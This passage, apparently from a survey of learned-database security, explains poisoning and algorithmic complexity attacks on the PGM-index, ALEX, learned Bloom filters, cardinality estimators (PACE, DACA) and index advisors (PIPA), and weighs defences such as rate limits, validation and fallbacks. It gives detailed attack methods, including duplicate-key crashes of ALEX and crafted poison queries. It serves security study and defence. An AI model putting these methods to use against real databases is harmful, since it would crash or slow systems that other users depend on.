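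The index grew 120-fold on YCSB mostly because it was so small at first. YCSB's keys are almost evenly spread, so 663 segments were enough for 200 million of them. The attack added about 79,000 segments there, and almost the same number on Longitudes and Longlat, which had started with 13,700 and 58,100. This roughly fits each new segment taking 257 poison keys, since 20 million poison keys would then add about 78,000 segments. The relative growth is therefore largest where the learned index had saved the most memory.

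A smaller tolerance reduces the growth factor but not the size of the poisoned index. With ε = 16, the number of segments on YCSB grew only 11.6-fold, from about 70,000 to 810,000. With ε = 128, the poisoned index had 79,800 segments, slightly more than the clean index with ε = 16.

The same poison keys also work on other learned indexes. FITing-Tree, another index built from line segments, grew by 1.25 to 18.5 times on the six datasets. ALEX also grew when the poison was present from the start, by 99 times on YCSB. The RMI cannot grow, because the operator fixes the number of models, but its lookups became up to 1.33 times slower. PGM-Attack harmed the RMI more than the attack designed for it did. Sato and colleagues suggest that squared error is a poor guide to search time, because a few huge errors can dominate it while adding little to the average search time.

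### What the attacker needs

All these attacks assume an attacker who knows every legitimate key and can add keys before the operator builds the index. Kornaropoulos and colleagues defend the assumption about knowing the keys partly by noting that most research on learned indexes uses public datasets. Public data makes the experiments easy to repeat, but a company's table of usernames is not normally public. They also suggest that an attacker who knows only the general distribution of the keys could use a substitute dataset to choose which keys to add, though they did not test this.

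Sato and colleagues tested an attacker who knows the keys but not the tolerance, ε. On Amzn, where the true ε was 128, guessing 32 produced 1.36 times as many segments instead of 2.50. On YCSB, even the worst guess produced 22.7 times as many. Knowing the exact tolerance is helpful but not essential. Knowing the keys may matter more, since the attack places its poison right beside them.

The number of poison keys is another obstacle, since 10% means 20 million to 80 million new keys for these datasets. Someone registering one username per second would need about 231 days to add 20 million. With 1% poison, YCSB still needed 15.5 times as many segments, but the other five datasets needed only 1.08 to 1.63 times as many. The attack is more realistic where an operator imports large batches of data from outside. Kornaropoulos and colleagues give the examples of patients contributing medical data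 and security teams pooling technical signs of break-ins.

Computing 10% poison for ε = 128 took between 1 and 14.7 hours on eight processor threads, which is manageable for an attacker who can prepare in advance. But the calculation is for one exact set of keys, and the experiments assume that no others arrive before the operator builds the index. On a busy site, many new keys would arrive, and each would raise the rank of every larger key.

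The attacks insert poison only between the smallest and largest existing keys, because values outside that range would be easy to spot. They therefore cannot poison the online shop's order numbers, which have no gaps. Usernames are more exposed because most possible names are unused.

### Proposed defences

The usual defences against poisoned regression look for outliers, but these poison keys sit in crowded parts of the key range, right next to legitimate keys. One such defence, TRIM, treats the points that cause the largest errors as poison. Kornaropoulos and colleagues expect it to fail on an index for two reasons. Removing a key changes the ranks of all the larger ones, so TRIM would have to keep recalculating them, and it would probably discard many legitimate keys along with the poison. They did not test this prediction by running TRIM on their poisoned data.

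Another option is to use a model that is harder to distort. Kornaropoulos and colleagues warn that a more complex model would use more memory and time, which could remove the reason for using a learned index. The logarithmic methods that Bachfischer and colleagues tested are more promising, because they still fit straight lines and only change how the software chooses them. So far the evidence for them comes from 1,000 synthetic keys.

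For the PGM-index, the operator could run the attack first and add its poison keys as dummy entries, so that a real attacker would gain less. But the index would be as large from the start as the attack would have made it. Sato and colleagues suggest allowing larger errors in regions that are hard to fit, or storing suspicious keys in a separate structure, but they did not build either defense.

Their upper limits are more immediately useful, because an operator who can accept a certain growth in error or size can calculate how many new keys the index can take before any attack could push it past that limit. A simpler check is to compare the number of segments with the number in the previous build. Adding 10% more keys at random increased the size of the PGM-index by no more than 2% on five of the six datasets, so a sudden doubling would stand out. A large import of unusual but genuine data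 could have the same effect, so a doubling would not prove an attack, but the operator could switch to a B+-tree while investigating.

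## Crafted insertions and queries against structures in use

An attacker who cannot add keys before the operator builds an index may still be able to mount an algorithmic complexity attack afterwards, using the same operations as any customer. Such attacks predate learned indexes. For example, a hash table spreads its keys over many short lists, and an attacker can slow down lookups by inserting keys that all land in the same list, which each lookup must then search through. Learned indexes that accept insertions are new targets because they keep reorganising themselves by rules that work well on typical data.

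### How ALEX makes room for new keys

Most of the research concerns ALEX, which Ding, Minhas and colleagues (2019) found to be up to 4.1 times as fast as a B+-tree on mixtures of lookups and insertions.

ALEX is a tree whose bottom nodes, called data nodes, hold keys in arrays with gaps between the keys. Each data node has a linear formula that predicts a key's position in its array. ALEX inserts a new key at the predicted position and, if another key is already there, shifts the neighbouring keys towards the nearest gap.

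A data node counts as full when keys take up 80% of its slots. When a node with 1,000 slots receives its 801st key, ALEX may copy the keys into a larger array that is 60% full (1,335 slots), or it may split the node in two, for instance when insertions have been causing too many shifts. A split cuts the node's range of key values in half, however many keys lie on each side.

The nodes higher up contain arrays of pointers. Each pointer stands for an equal slice of the key range, so a formula can compute which one to follow without searching. A data node that covers several slices has several pointers leading to it, and when it splits, ALEX divides them between the two halves. If the node has only one pointer, ALEX doubles the parent's whole array, which splits every slice in two. It never refits the parent's formula to the data, because that would take a lot of computation.

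### Exhausting memory from the edge of a node

In *Learned Systems Security* (2022), an earlier version of their framework paper, Schuster, Zhou and colleagues explain how an attacker can abuse the doubling. Suppose a parent node covers keys from 0 to 8 billion with eight pointers, four of which lead to a data node for the lower half. The attacker keeps inserting keys close to 0.

| Splits so far | Range of the crowded node | Pointers in the parent's array |
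|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 4 billion | 8 |
| 1 | 0 to 2 billion | 8 |
| 2 | 0 to 1 billion | 8 |
| 3 | 0 to 500 million | 16 |
| 4 | 0 to 250 million | 32 |
| 20 | 0 to about 3,800 | 2,097,152 |

Each split leaves all the attacker's keys in the lower half, which soon has to split again. The first two splits use up the spare pointers, and every later one doubles the array. Each doubling gives the other data nodes more spare pointers, which are useless while the insertions stay at the edge. With ordinary insertions, splits occur all over the key range and gradually use the spare pointers. Inserting at the edge matters because a split through the middle of a cluster would divide the attacker's keys between two nodes and relieve the crowding.

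At 8 bytes per pointer, the array in the last row takes up 16 MB, the largest size ALEX allows by default. ALEX then has to add a new level to the tree, where the growth can start again. The attacker picks a random place in the key range, inserts 10,000 neighbouring keys in descending order, and moves on to another place, all without needing to know where the edges are.

Schuster and colleagues loaded 10 million keys before attacking. On a machine with 16 GB of memory, ALEX crashed after 14 seconds and 14 million insertions. With 512 GB, it crashed after 12 minutes on YCSB, the dataset of evenly spread keys, and after 15 minutes on a dataset of longitudes. The same number of ordinary insertions used just over 10 GB. The crash took longer on the longitudes because they are packed more densely, so the attacker's keys more often ran past the edge of the node into the next one.

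The growth is exponential within each array, but the 16 MB limit makes it closer to linear overall. Fourteen million insertions at 10,000 per place cover 1,400 places, with about 11 MB for each. The attack needed a million insertions per second to finish in 14 seconds, which is plausible for a program with direct access to the database but not for someone filling in a registration form.

### The same key many times

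Yang, Kornaropoulos and Cheng (2024), in *Algorithmic Complexity Attacks on Dynamic Learned Indexes*, found an attack that takes far less effort when the index accepts duplicate keys. ALEX splits a node by halving its key range, which can never separate identical keys. In their example, a node covering 10 to 20 holds 200 copies of the key 13. Inserting one more copy pushes the amount of key shifting above ALEX's threshold, so the node splits and all 201 copies move to the node for 10 to 15. ALEX reinserts them one at a time, which causes the same shifts and another split, to 12.5 to 15, then to 12.5 to 13.75, and so on until memory runs out. On a 256 GB machine the index grew by 0.84 GB per second and crashed after about five minutes. More memory would only have delayed the crash.

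The table shows how many insertions each attack needed to exhaust 64 GB in Yang and colleagues' tests, again starting from 10 million keys.

| Dataset | Duplicate keys | Schuster and colleagues' attack |
|---|---|---|
| Longitudes | 423 | 63 million |
| Longlat | 428 | 2,069 |
| YCSB | 662 | 1,024 |
| Lognormal | 526 | No crash; 5 GB used after 200 million |

The duplicate attack worked on every dataset and on machines with up to 384 GB, and never needed more than 692 insertions. The right-hand column is harder to interpret because Schuster and colleagues themselves needed about 280 million insertions to exhaust 512 GB on YCSB, while Yang and colleagues report that 1,024 were enough for 384 GB. Yang and colleagues don't explain the gap, which may come from differences in setup.

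Duplicates are normal in many indexes. An index on the customer numbers in the shop's orders table would hold 100 copies of the café's number, and a customer with enough orders might crash it by accident. An index on usernames would reject the second copy. Luo, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Robustness Issues of Updatable Learned Indexes*, consider the attack easy to prevent by keeping duplicates in a separate list outside the node's array. They did not test this, but it would stop duplicates from piling up in the array and triggering the splitting.

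Yang and colleagues' second memory attack needs no duplicates but does much less damage. It adds just enough keys to push selected nodes past the 80% limit, so that ALEX moves them to arrays that are 60% full. Large nodes waste more memory when they expand but may need more keys to reach the limit, so the attacker solves a knapsack problem to choose the set of nodes that wastes the most memory for a fixed number of keys. An attacker with full knowledge of the index raised memory use by 13% to 33%. The increase is modest because going from 80% full to 60% full takes only a third more space.

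The third attack slows the index down. Making ALEX expand a troubled node instead of splitting it might prevent the crash caused by the duplicate problem. Yang and colleagues built this version and attacked it by inserting runs of consecutive keys into the largest node. A straight line fits such a node badly, and ALEX kept refitting the line without improving it. Attackers who knew the index or the distribution of its keys made the modified version 31 to 1,641 times slower when half of all operations were insertions. The abstract gives the 1,641 figure without mentioning the modification. The original ALEX became 2.1 to 8.8 times slower under the same kind of workload and up to 12 times slower when 90% of operations were lookups, although on two datasets it ran out of memory before its speed could be measured.

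### Telling an attack from ordinary growth

Jue (2026), in *Poisoning Learned Index Structures*, compared insertions at run time with poisoning before construction. Poisoning before construction slowed ALEX's lookups by a factor of at most 1.03, and the differences looked like measurement noise. For the run-time attack, Jue started with up to a million keys, inserted up to 200,000 more in batches, and timed lookups of the original keys after each batch. Those lookups became up to 2.8 times slower. The timings excluded the insertions, so a user searching while ALEX reorganised its nodes might have waited longer.

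One version of the run-time attack inspected the index and placed keys beside the longest packed stretch in its largest node. The other drew keys at random from the whole key range. The informed attack peaked slightly higher on some datasets, but by the end the random keys had often done as much harm or more. Jue concludes that even unsophisticated attackers can slow ALEX down.

Growth alone may explain part of the slowdown. If a shop with a million usernames gains 200,000 more, lookups will probably slow down somewhat no matter who registers them, because the index is larger and many nodes have split. Inserting the same number of genuine keys, held back from the same dataset, and measuring the slowdown again would separate the effect of growth from that of the crafted keys. If genuine keys also made lookups 2.8 times slower, the cause would be ALEX's poor handling of growth, and little of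 the slowdown could be attributed to an attack. Jue argues that such a control is necessary and says the study has one, but the results section gives no slowdown for it. The run-time tests also lack a B-tree for comparison. The factor of 2.8 is therefore best read as the combined effect of growth and the choice of keys.

A slowdown in ALEX may have an ordinary cause rather than an attack. Luo and colleagues ran 124 tests without an attacker on datasets of 200 million keys, varying how many keys the index started with and the order in which the rest were inserted. The gap between ALEX's best and worst lookup speeds reached 84% of its speed in a standard test, compared with at most 10% for two conventional indexes. In one test, inserting keys in sorted order, as is common with timestamps, caused 500 times as many structural changes as inserting the same keys in random order, and lookups were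 about half as fast afterward.

Some of the failures closely resemble the attacks. On a dataset of Facebook user IDs, which contains a few enormous values, ALEX created about 100 million empty data nodes and used six times its normal space. Luo and colleagues suspect that its rule of halving the key range caused this, because a range stretched by a few extreme values can need many halvings before the ordinary keys separate. In another experiment, they added a single key near the largest possible 64-bit number to the initial data, which an attacker or a corrupted record could also do. They then inserted keys that were all larger than the rest of that data, as new order numbers would be. Lookups slowed down in 75% of the tests, and in the worst one lookup speed fell by 80%.

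Jue's attacks also had the least effect on the Facebook IDs. The extreme values probably explain this too, because keys drawn at random from such a wide range mostly land in its empty part, far from the keys that people look up.

### Queries that fool a learned Bloom filter

All the attacks so far require permission to insert keys, but lookups alone can be enough to attack a Bloom filter, a compact summary of a set that a database can check before searching for a key on disk. A classical Bloom filter is a row of bits that all start at 0. For each stored key, several hash functions, which turn a key into seemingly random numbers, pick positions in the row, and the filter sets the bits there to 1. To look up a key, the filter checks the bits at that key's positions. If any bit is 0, the key is certainly absent and the database can skip the disk. If all are 1, the key is probably present, but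 it may be absent if other keys set those bits. Such a false positive makes the database search the disk unnecessarily.

A learned Bloom filter puts a model in front. The model estimates how likely it is that a key belongs to the set, and the filter accepts any key that scores above a threshold. The rest go to a smaller classical filter, the backup, which makes sure that no stored key is rejected. The false-positive rate is

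f = m + (1 − m) × b,

where m is the share of absent keys that the model accepts and b is the backup's own false-positive rate. If both are 0.5%, f is about 1%. Almashaqbeh, Bishop and Tirmazi (2024), in *Adversary Resilient Learned Bloom Filters*, report that the games company Roblox used learned Bloom filters to cut the cost of certain production queries by 25%.

That 1% holds for ordinary lookups, but an attacker can search for keys that the model accepts, and for those f is 100%, however good the backup is. The search is easier than with a classical filter, where changing one character of a key gives entirely different bits. A model has learned patterns, so a key that resembles one false positive has a good chance of being another. Almashaqbeh and colleagues describe earlier work in which Reviriego and colleagues demonstrated such attacks, either by slightly altering a known false positive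 or by giving an absent key features that make the model accept it.

The harm depends on how much a useless search slows the database. Almashaqbeh and colleagues cite slowdowns of up to 8 times in the database RocksDB and 2 times in LevelDB from crafted false positives. Both databases use classical filters, so these figures indicate how much false positives can slow a database, but not how many an attacker could obtain from a learned filter.

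Reviriego and colleagues proposed switching to a classical filter after detecting an attack, or adding a second backup, but did not measure how well either works. A stronger approach starts from *Bloom Filters in Adversarial Environments* (2014), which proves that a classical filter can resist attackers who adapt their queries to earlier answers. The filter scrambles each item with a secret cryptographic key before hashing it, so attackers can't use earlier answers to predict later ones. The only extra memory it needs is for the secret key, and a version based on the AES cipher ran about as fast as an unprotected filter.

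Protecting the backup in this way would not protect a learned filter, because keys that the model accepts never reach it. Almashaqbeh and colleagues therefore build on a design in which the model only sorts keys into groups, each with a backup filter of its own. They define security through games. In one, the attacker chooses the stored set, makes a limited number of queries, and must then name a new false positive. The filter is secure if the attacker succeeds no more often than the intended rate ε. In a harder game the attacker may decline to guess, winning 1/ε for a correct guess and losing 1/(1 − ε) for a wrong one. With ε = 1%, that means winning 100 or losing about 1.01, so blind guessing earns nothing on average:

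0.01 × 100 − 0.99 × 1.01 ≈ 0.

An attacker who can reliably earn more has learned something about the filter. Of the team's two designs, PRP-LBF is provably secure when the attacker controls some or all of the queries, and Cuckoo-LBF is secure in the harder game.

The proofs hold only if nobody adds keys after construction, so they do not cover a table of usernames that grows every day. They also cover only new false positives. At a 1% false-positive rate, an attacker needs about a hundred random lookups to find one and can then repeat it indefinitely, though a database can cache the result of a repeated search. The protection may also use up some of the memory that the model saves, since the extra space it needs grows at the same rate as the size of a classical filter. In Almashaqbeh and colleagues' evaluation, the protected learned filters still used memory more efficiently than earlier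 protected classical ones.

### Detection, rate limits and guarantees

An operator could watch for users whose insertions cause unusually many splits. Schuster and colleagues point out that an index normally has no information about which user sent a key, so the database would have to pass it down. The threshold for flagging a user would need tuning for each deployment, and an attacker could stay below it by inserting slowly, mixing in harmless operations or using several accounts.

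Rate limits work much better against some of these attacks than others. At ten insertions per second, the 14 million insertions that crashed the 16 GB machine would take about 16 days, while the 692 duplicates would take just over a minute. A cap on the index's memory would protect the rest of the machine from both attacks, but the index might then refuse insertions from everyone.

Changing the structure is more reliable, though it can sacrifice some of the speed that justified a learned index. If ALEX divided the keys evenly at each split, as a B-tree does, a cluster could not stay together. But Yang and colleagues note that the simple formulas in the upper nodes depend on equal slices of the key range. They also consider collecting new keys in a buffer and merging them later, which would avoid the gapped arrays but add copying. Luo and colleagues left buffered designs out of their tests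 because earlier comparisons had found them slower.

Luo and colleagues tested two remedies that need no redesign, both on ordinary workloads. The first adds 1% artificial keys during training and then removes them, so that the model fits the initial data less tightly. This often helped LIPP, another updatable learned index, but made ALEX up to 50% slower in some tests. The second is to rebuild the index regularly. LIPP outperformed the conventional indexes as long as keys inserted since the last build made up less than 10% of the total. For ALEX the limit was about 40%, and on the harder datasets it did worse than they did even when freshly built. Rebuilding would also remove oversized pointer arrays, but the duplicate attack can crash ALEX long before the next rebuild is due.

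A worst-case guarantee that covers insertions rules out the crashes described here. The PGM-index has such a guarantee, while Schuster and colleagues found that some sequences of insertions can make FITing-Tree, like ALEX, extremely resource-intensive. The runs of consecutive keys that overwhelm ALEX have little effect on the PGM-index. Sato and colleagues explain that a single line segment can usually absorb them. The guarantee still allows the 120-fold growth they achieved with better-placed keys. An operator who relies on such a guarantee should therefore reserve memory for the guaranteed maximum, even if the index normally needs only a small fraction of it.

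## Poisoning the workload that query optimizers and index advisors learn from

Many cardinality estimators and index advisors learn from the queries people run, so an attacker may be able to poison them without permission to change any data. The attacker runs unusual but valid queries, the database records them with their true row counts, and the model learns from them at its next update. Other people's queries may then run slowly.

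An attacker who can run any query can slow the database down in simpler ways than poisoning a model, but the slowdown ends when the attacker stops or the operator closes the account. A poisoned model keeps producing bad plans until someone repairs or replaces it.

### From executed queries to slow plans

A query-driven estimator turns each query into a list of numbers and learns to predict the row count from that list, without reading the stored rows. In Zhang and colleagues' encoding, the list starts with a 1 or a 0 for each table, depending on whether the query uses it. Then it has a lower and an upper limit for each column, scaled to run from 0 to 1. If the shop's order totals range from €0 to €200, a search for orders between €50 and €100 has the limits 0.25 and 0.5 for that column, and 0 and 1 for every column it doesn't restrict.

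Once the query has run, the database has the true count and can use it with the query as a training example. Some commercial databases already use these estimators, which usually update incrementally by adjusting the current model slightly to fit the newest queries.

The optimizer puts the estimated row count into a cost formula for each way of joining two tables. Suppose a nested loop costs 1 + 0.5 × rows and a hash join, which needs more setup, costs 30 + 0.01 × rows.

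| Matching rows | Cost of nested loop | Cost of hash join |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 30 |
| 100 | 51 | 31 |
| 1,000,000 | 500,001 | 10,030 |

The nested loop takes less work up to about 59 rows. If the estimator predicts 2 rows for the café's 100 orders, the optimizer picks the nested loop, which takes 51 units of work instead of 31. If it predicts 2 rows and a million arrive, the query takes 50 times as much work as it should. Predicting a million rows when only 2 match wastes just 28 units. Underestimates are therefore more dangerous here than overestimates, although the Q-error weights both equally.

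*Algorithmic Complexity Attacks on All Learned Cardinality Estimators* gives an extreme example, a query that joins five tables of a film database. With an accurate estimate of about 9.5 billion rows, the optimizer used hash joins, and the query took 4,101 seconds, a little over an hour. After an attack, the estimator predicted a single row. The optimizer switched to nested loops for the last three joins, and the query took 96,617 seconds, or nearly 27 hours.

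### How PACE chooses its queries

Zhang and colleagues' PACE attack assumes an attacker who cannot see the stored rows or the estimator's type or parameters. The attacker does know the table and column names, can run queries and count the rows they return, and can see the estimates through a command such as EXPLAIN. These assumptions fit an employee with read-only access much better than a visitor to the shop's website.

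Zhang and colleagues give the example of an employee who is being dismissed, cannot delete anything, and wants revenge without being noticed. In their other example, a cloud company rents a database from a competitor and poisons it to damage the competitor's reputation. This is less convincing because the attacker would slow down only its own rented database, unless the competitor trains one estimator on several customers' queries.

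PACE first identifies the type of model it is attacking. It trains one model of each of six types, then gives these and the hidden model the same test queries, varying the number of columns and the width of the ranges. Errors and response times differ by type. A recurrent neural network, for example, takes longer as the number of columns grows because it processes a query piece by piece. PACE lists each model's errors and response times and picks the type whose list is closest to the hidden model's by cosine similarity. It identified the type correctly 87.5% of the time. Wrong guesses made the attack 8.2% less effective on average and 32% less effective in the worst case.

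Next, PACE trains a substitute model of that type, which it can inspect freely. The substitute learns to match both the hidden model's estimates and the true counts. Attacks designed on it were 32% more effective than attacks designed on a substitute trained to match only the estimates.

The attacker then has to choose the poison queries. Their true counts are all correct, since the database computes them. The damage arises because the same internal numbers produce every estimate, so adjusting them to fit one group of queries can spoil the estimates for another. The attacker's problem can be written as

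maximise over P: Σ Q(f_w(P)(t), c(t)), summed over the target queries t,

where P is the set of poison queries, c(t) is the true count for t, Q is the Q-error, and f_w(P) is the estimator after it has trained on P. Each training step changes the estimator's internal numbers, w, by

w ← w − α × ∇ Σ Q(f_w(p), c(p)), summed over the poison queries p,

where ∇ gives the direction in which the error rises fastest and α sets the size of the step. The problem has two levels because every change to P also changes how the model trains. A simpler attack chooses queries that the current model estimates badly, without considering what the model will learn from them. PACE caused about twice as much error as the best attack of this kind.

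PACE trains a neural network, the generator, to turn random numbers into queries, rather than searching for queries one at a time. One part of the generator chooses the tables, another the lower limit for each column, and a third the width of the range, so the upper limit cannot fall below the lower one. PACE generates a batch of queries, obtains their true counts, trains the substitute on them for one step, measures the substitute's error on the target queries, and adjusts the generator to increase that error. Alternating single steps was 9.7 times faster than fully training the generator and the substitute in turn, and 21% more effective. Training took between three minutes and about an hour, depending on the dataset.

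A database might exclude unusual queries from training, so PACE also trains a detector on past queries. The detector compresses each query into fewer numbers and then reconstructs it, with larger errors for unusual queries. When the error is too large, PACE adjusts the generator to produce more ordinary queries. On a table of New York vehicle registrations, this reduced the statistical difference between the poison queries and past queries by 72%, and the damage by only 7.6%.

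However, the detector needs examples of past queries, while Zhang and colleagues assume that the attacker cannot see the estimator's training queries. The attacker must also know which queries to target. An employee may have this information from daily work, but an outsider probably would not.

### Larger errors and slower queries

Zhang and colleagues trained each estimator on 10,000 queries, attacked it with 450 more, and measured its accuracy on another 1,000. They also timed 20 queries that join several tables. In their opening example, a simple neural network on the film database, the average Q-error rose from 11.1 to 2,658 (239-fold) and the run time from 560 to 2,412 seconds (4.3-fold). The abstract instead reports a 178-fold loss of accuracy and a tenfold loss of speed.

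The example covers one model on one dataset, while the abstract summarises results for many. The results varied widely by dataset. The slowdowns are for the five neural-network models.

| Dataset | Average increase in Q-error | Range of slowdowns | Average slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| DMV (vehicle registrations, one table) | 26× | Not timed | Not timed |
| IMDB (films) | 370× | 1.9–8.8× | 4.9× |
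| TPC-H (standard business benchmark) | 138× | 4.0–8.9× | 6.9× |
| STATS (question-and-answer site) | 89× | 7.6–11.6× | 9.0× |

The four increases in error average 156, so the 178 must come from a different way of averaging. The tenfold slowdown is near the top of the range. Only 2 of the 15 timed combinations reached it, and the average was 6.9-fold. IMDB had the largest increase in error but the smallest average slowdown, which makes sense if the slowdown depends on whether a wrong estimate changes the plan.

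Randomly generated queries, used as a control, slowed the database by at most about 7%, so the choice of queries matters. Doubling or quadrupling the number of poison queries added little, but halving it to 225 roughly halved the increase in error on IMDB. The sixth model, a plain linear regression, was much harder to poison, though it was usually less accurate before the attack.

The main weakness of the experiment is that the estimator's update trains only on the 450 poison queries, which amount to about 5% of the original training set. On a busy database, normal queries would arrive at the same time and probably limit the damage. In another test, Zhang and colleagues alternated attacks with training on 2,000 normal queries. After the first round, each attack still raised the average error 22-fold, but each attack's update again trained only on poison queries.

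Another team's results also suggest that the slowdown depends heavily on the setup. *Algorithmic Complexity Attacks on All Learned Cardinality Estimators* compares its own attack with PACE, and both studies tested an estimator called MSCN. Zhang and colleagues made queries that relied on MSCN 8.8 times slower on IMDB and 7.9 times slower on STATS. In the later study, PACE made them only 1.6 and 1.3 times slower. The studies used different training sets and timed different queries, so neither result refutes the other, but a tenfold slowdown may not be typical.

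### Changing the stored rows instead

PACE has no effect on data-driven estimators, which learn from the stored rows and ignore past queries. *Algorithmic Complexity Attacks on All Learned Cardinality Estimators* targets them with DACA, an attack that deletes or duplicates rows in one table. The estimator trains on the altered data and is then tested on the original data. In practice, an attacker would have to change the rows before training and restore them afterwards.

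A few rows can greatly affect the result of a query that joins tables. Suppose the shop keeps its customers in a separate table, where the café has one row. Deleting that row removes all 100 of the café's orders from the result of any query that joins the two tables. If the attacker deletes the row before training and restores it afterwards, the estimator may predict zero rows for a query that returns 100.

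DACA doesn't need to know what kind of estimator it faces. Good estimators come close to the true counts in their training data, so the attack treats those counts as the estimates and chooses changes that maximise

Σ max((C′ + 1) / (C + 1), (C + 1) / (C′ + 1)), summed over the target queries,

where C is the true count in the original data and C′ the count in the altered data. Adding 1 avoids division by zero. Deleting the café's row gives a ratio of 101 / 1 = 101, whereas duplicating it gives only 201 / 101, or about 2. Making rows disappear before training can therefore do far more damage than adding copies.

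Finding the best set of changes is NP-hard (no known method does it efficiently in every case), so DACA uses a greedy method. For deletions, the result is provably at least 1 − κ times the optimum, where κ depends on how much the effect of deleting a row varies with which other rows are deleted.

This guarantee can be very weak. Suppose a query returns 2,000 rows, half of them through one row of the attacked table and half through another. Deleting one of those two rows raises the ratio from 1 to about 2, but deleting the second raises it to 2,001. Because the two increases differ so much, the proof guarantees only about 0.05% of the optimum. In the experiments, the greedy method did much better than such a weak guarantee, and caused more damage than random changes and two general-purpose search methods.

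The team attacked six estimators, including some that learn from both queries and data. Total run time rose by factors of 1.6 to 4.3 on STATS and 6.3 to 20 on IMDB, while random changes added at most about 10%. According to the abstract, changing 0.8% of the database was enough, which on IMDB meant about 500,000 changes, equal to 20% of the rows in the table of film titles. Smaller attacks did much less harm. In a test on STATS with estimates that exactly matched the altered data, the queries took 172,284 seconds when the attacker could change up to 20% of the table and 29,167 seconds when the limit was 1.25%.

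DACA is black-box only with respect to the model. The attacker needs the complete results of the target queries and permission to delete or duplicate rows on a large scale. Someone with that much access could do more serious damage by deleting data.

The results are more useful as a warning about outdated estimators, and the team treats ordinary data changes as a kind of attack on them. A large import soon after training could have the same effect if the new rows match many rows in other tables. DACA estimates the worst case, while a typical import would probably have an effect closer to that of the random changes.

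### Misleading an index advisor

Attackers can also poison index advisors through the workload. *Robustness of Updatable Learning-based Index Advisors against Poisoning Attack* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes franchisees that share a supplier's cloud system. If one franchisee submits abnormal queries just before the advisor retrains, all of them may get worse indexes. To use the paper's attack, PIPA, an attacker must know the structure of the tables, be able to submit queries and see which indexes the advisor recommends, but doesn't need access to the stored data, the normal workload or the advisor's internals.

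PIPA first probes the advisor by submitting queries that would benefit from indexes on particular columns and noting which columns it recommends. It repeats this with new queries until it has used up a fixed budget, then uses the results to estimate a ranking of the columns. Columns that the advisor recommends across many different workloads are probably the ones that help the normal workload most, since the advisor trained on it.

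The attack then injects queries that make the top-ranked columns look less useful and the middle-ranked ones more useful. It promotes middle-ranked columns because some advisors still try out several sets of indexes for each workload after training, and would probably discard a useless index. An index on a middle-ranked column brings some benefit, so the advisor may settle for it without finding the better one. Other advisors recommend indexes in one step, and for them demoting the best columns can be enough.

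Zheng and colleagues generated the queries with a language model they trained to produce valid SQL that an index on chosen columns would speed up. Valid SQL alone is not enough, since queries from SQLsmith, a random query generator, left the advisor's recommendations unchanged in their example.

They measure the damage as the share of the original benefit that the attack destroys:

AD = (cost after attack − cost before attack) / (cost without indexes − cost before attack).

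In the example, the workload cost 1,224,504 without indexes and 917,628 with the advisor's original choice. After retraining on a workload with 1% injected queries, the advisor replaced one of its two indexes, and the cost rose to 1,101,153. The calculation is therefore

AD = (1,101,153 − 917,628) / (1,224,504 − 917,628) = 183,525 / 306,876 ≈ 0.60.

The attack removed about 60% of the indexes' benefit. The workload's cost was 20% higher than before the attack, but still 10% lower than with no indexes. AD can look alarming when the original indexes saved little, because even a small increase in cost is then a large share of the saving. Operators should therefore look at both the percentage increase in cost and the AD.

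Zheng and colleagues tested several learned advisors on different benchmarks and found that neither the one-step advisors nor those that try out several sets of indexes were robust. Conventional rule-based advisors have an AD of zero by definition, because past workloads do not affect their recommendations for the current workload.

Other learned components may be vulnerable for similar reasons. A learned optimizer such as Bao learns from how long whole plans take, so an attacker might distort those timings by overloading the machine while certain plans run. An automatic configuration tuner adjusts settings such as the memory available to each query, often by measuring how the database performs under its current workload. A burst of unusual queries during tuning might leave it with settings that work poorly for other users' queries. Zhang and colleagues suggest that PACE could be adapted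 to other learned components that predict numbers, but they tested it only on cardinality estimators.

### Screening, validation and fallback

The most direct defence is to screen queries before the model learns from them. Zhang and colleagues suggest training a filter on poison queries generated by PACE. They did not test this, and an attacker could respond by training the generator against a similar filter. Limiting how many training queries each account can contribute may be more reliable, because it does not require recognising poison queries. The attacker would then need several accounts, and normal queries would make up more of each update.

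An operator can also test a new model before using it, by running it on trusted queries whose rows have been recounted on the current data. If its estimates are much worse than the old model's, the operator keeps the old model. PACE raised the average error at least 26-fold on every dataset, so even a crude check should catch attacks of that size if the trusted queries resemble the ones under attack. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the database accepts every update without such a check.

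Before building any indexes, the operator can estimate the cost of the normal workload under the index advisor's old and new recommendations. In Zheng and colleagues' example, the operator would see the 20% increase. But if the workload really has changed, the old queries may no longer be a fair test.

Under DACA, the estimator is accurate until the rows change, so a check before the update would not stop the attack. The operator has to keep comparing estimates with true counts after the update, as Liu and colleagues' monitoring system does.

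If the learned estimate looks unreliable, the database can return to its histograms. It is hard to tell when to do this, because a large disagreement may only mean that the learned model is correcting an error in the histogram-based estimate. For the café's orders to Lyon, the histogram-based estimate is 2 and a good learned estimate is 100. An optimizer could choose the hash join whenever either estimate exceeds 59 rows. With the cost formulas above, this would waste at most 29 units when the larger estimate was wrong, and would avoid the worst nested loops unless both estimates were far too low. The PACE and DACA experiments do not include PostgreSQL's own estimates as a comparison, so they do not show how much an operator would gain by switching back.

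Combining several estimates gave some protection against DACA. *Algorithmic Complexity Attacks on All Learned Cardinality Estimators* trained a small neural network to weight the outputs of all six estimators. After the attack, the combination was the most accurate or close to it on both datasets, but not much better than the best single estimator. One of the six, RobustMSCN, already uses PostgreSQL's estimates as an input. Queries that used its estimates still became 1.6 times slower on STATS and 6.3 times slower on IMDB, among the smallest slowdowns on each dataset.

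*ZeroCard* (2025) describes an estimator that needs no data, past queries or retraining from the database it serves. This design would not make the updates that PACE depends on, though an attacker might still be able to poison the original training data. The paper also warns against the common shortcut of replacing an estimate of 0 with 1, because this does not fix the underlying error. For example, the optimizer chose the nested loops in the 27-hour film query with an estimate of exactly 1.

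## Inferring private data from answers and response times

When a database learns from one customer's queries and applies what it learned to another's, the second customer may be able to find out something about the first. An attacker can sometimes do this by sending ordinary queries and studying the answers and how long they take, without damaging the model.

### What Bao gives away about past queries

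Bao, the learned optimizer that Schuster and colleagues attacked, gets several plans for the same query from PostgreSQL's own optimizer, each with certain operations switched off, such as nested loops. A neural network predicts how long each plan will take, and Bao normally runs the one with the shortest predicted time. It records the actual time and regularly retrains the network on recent queries.

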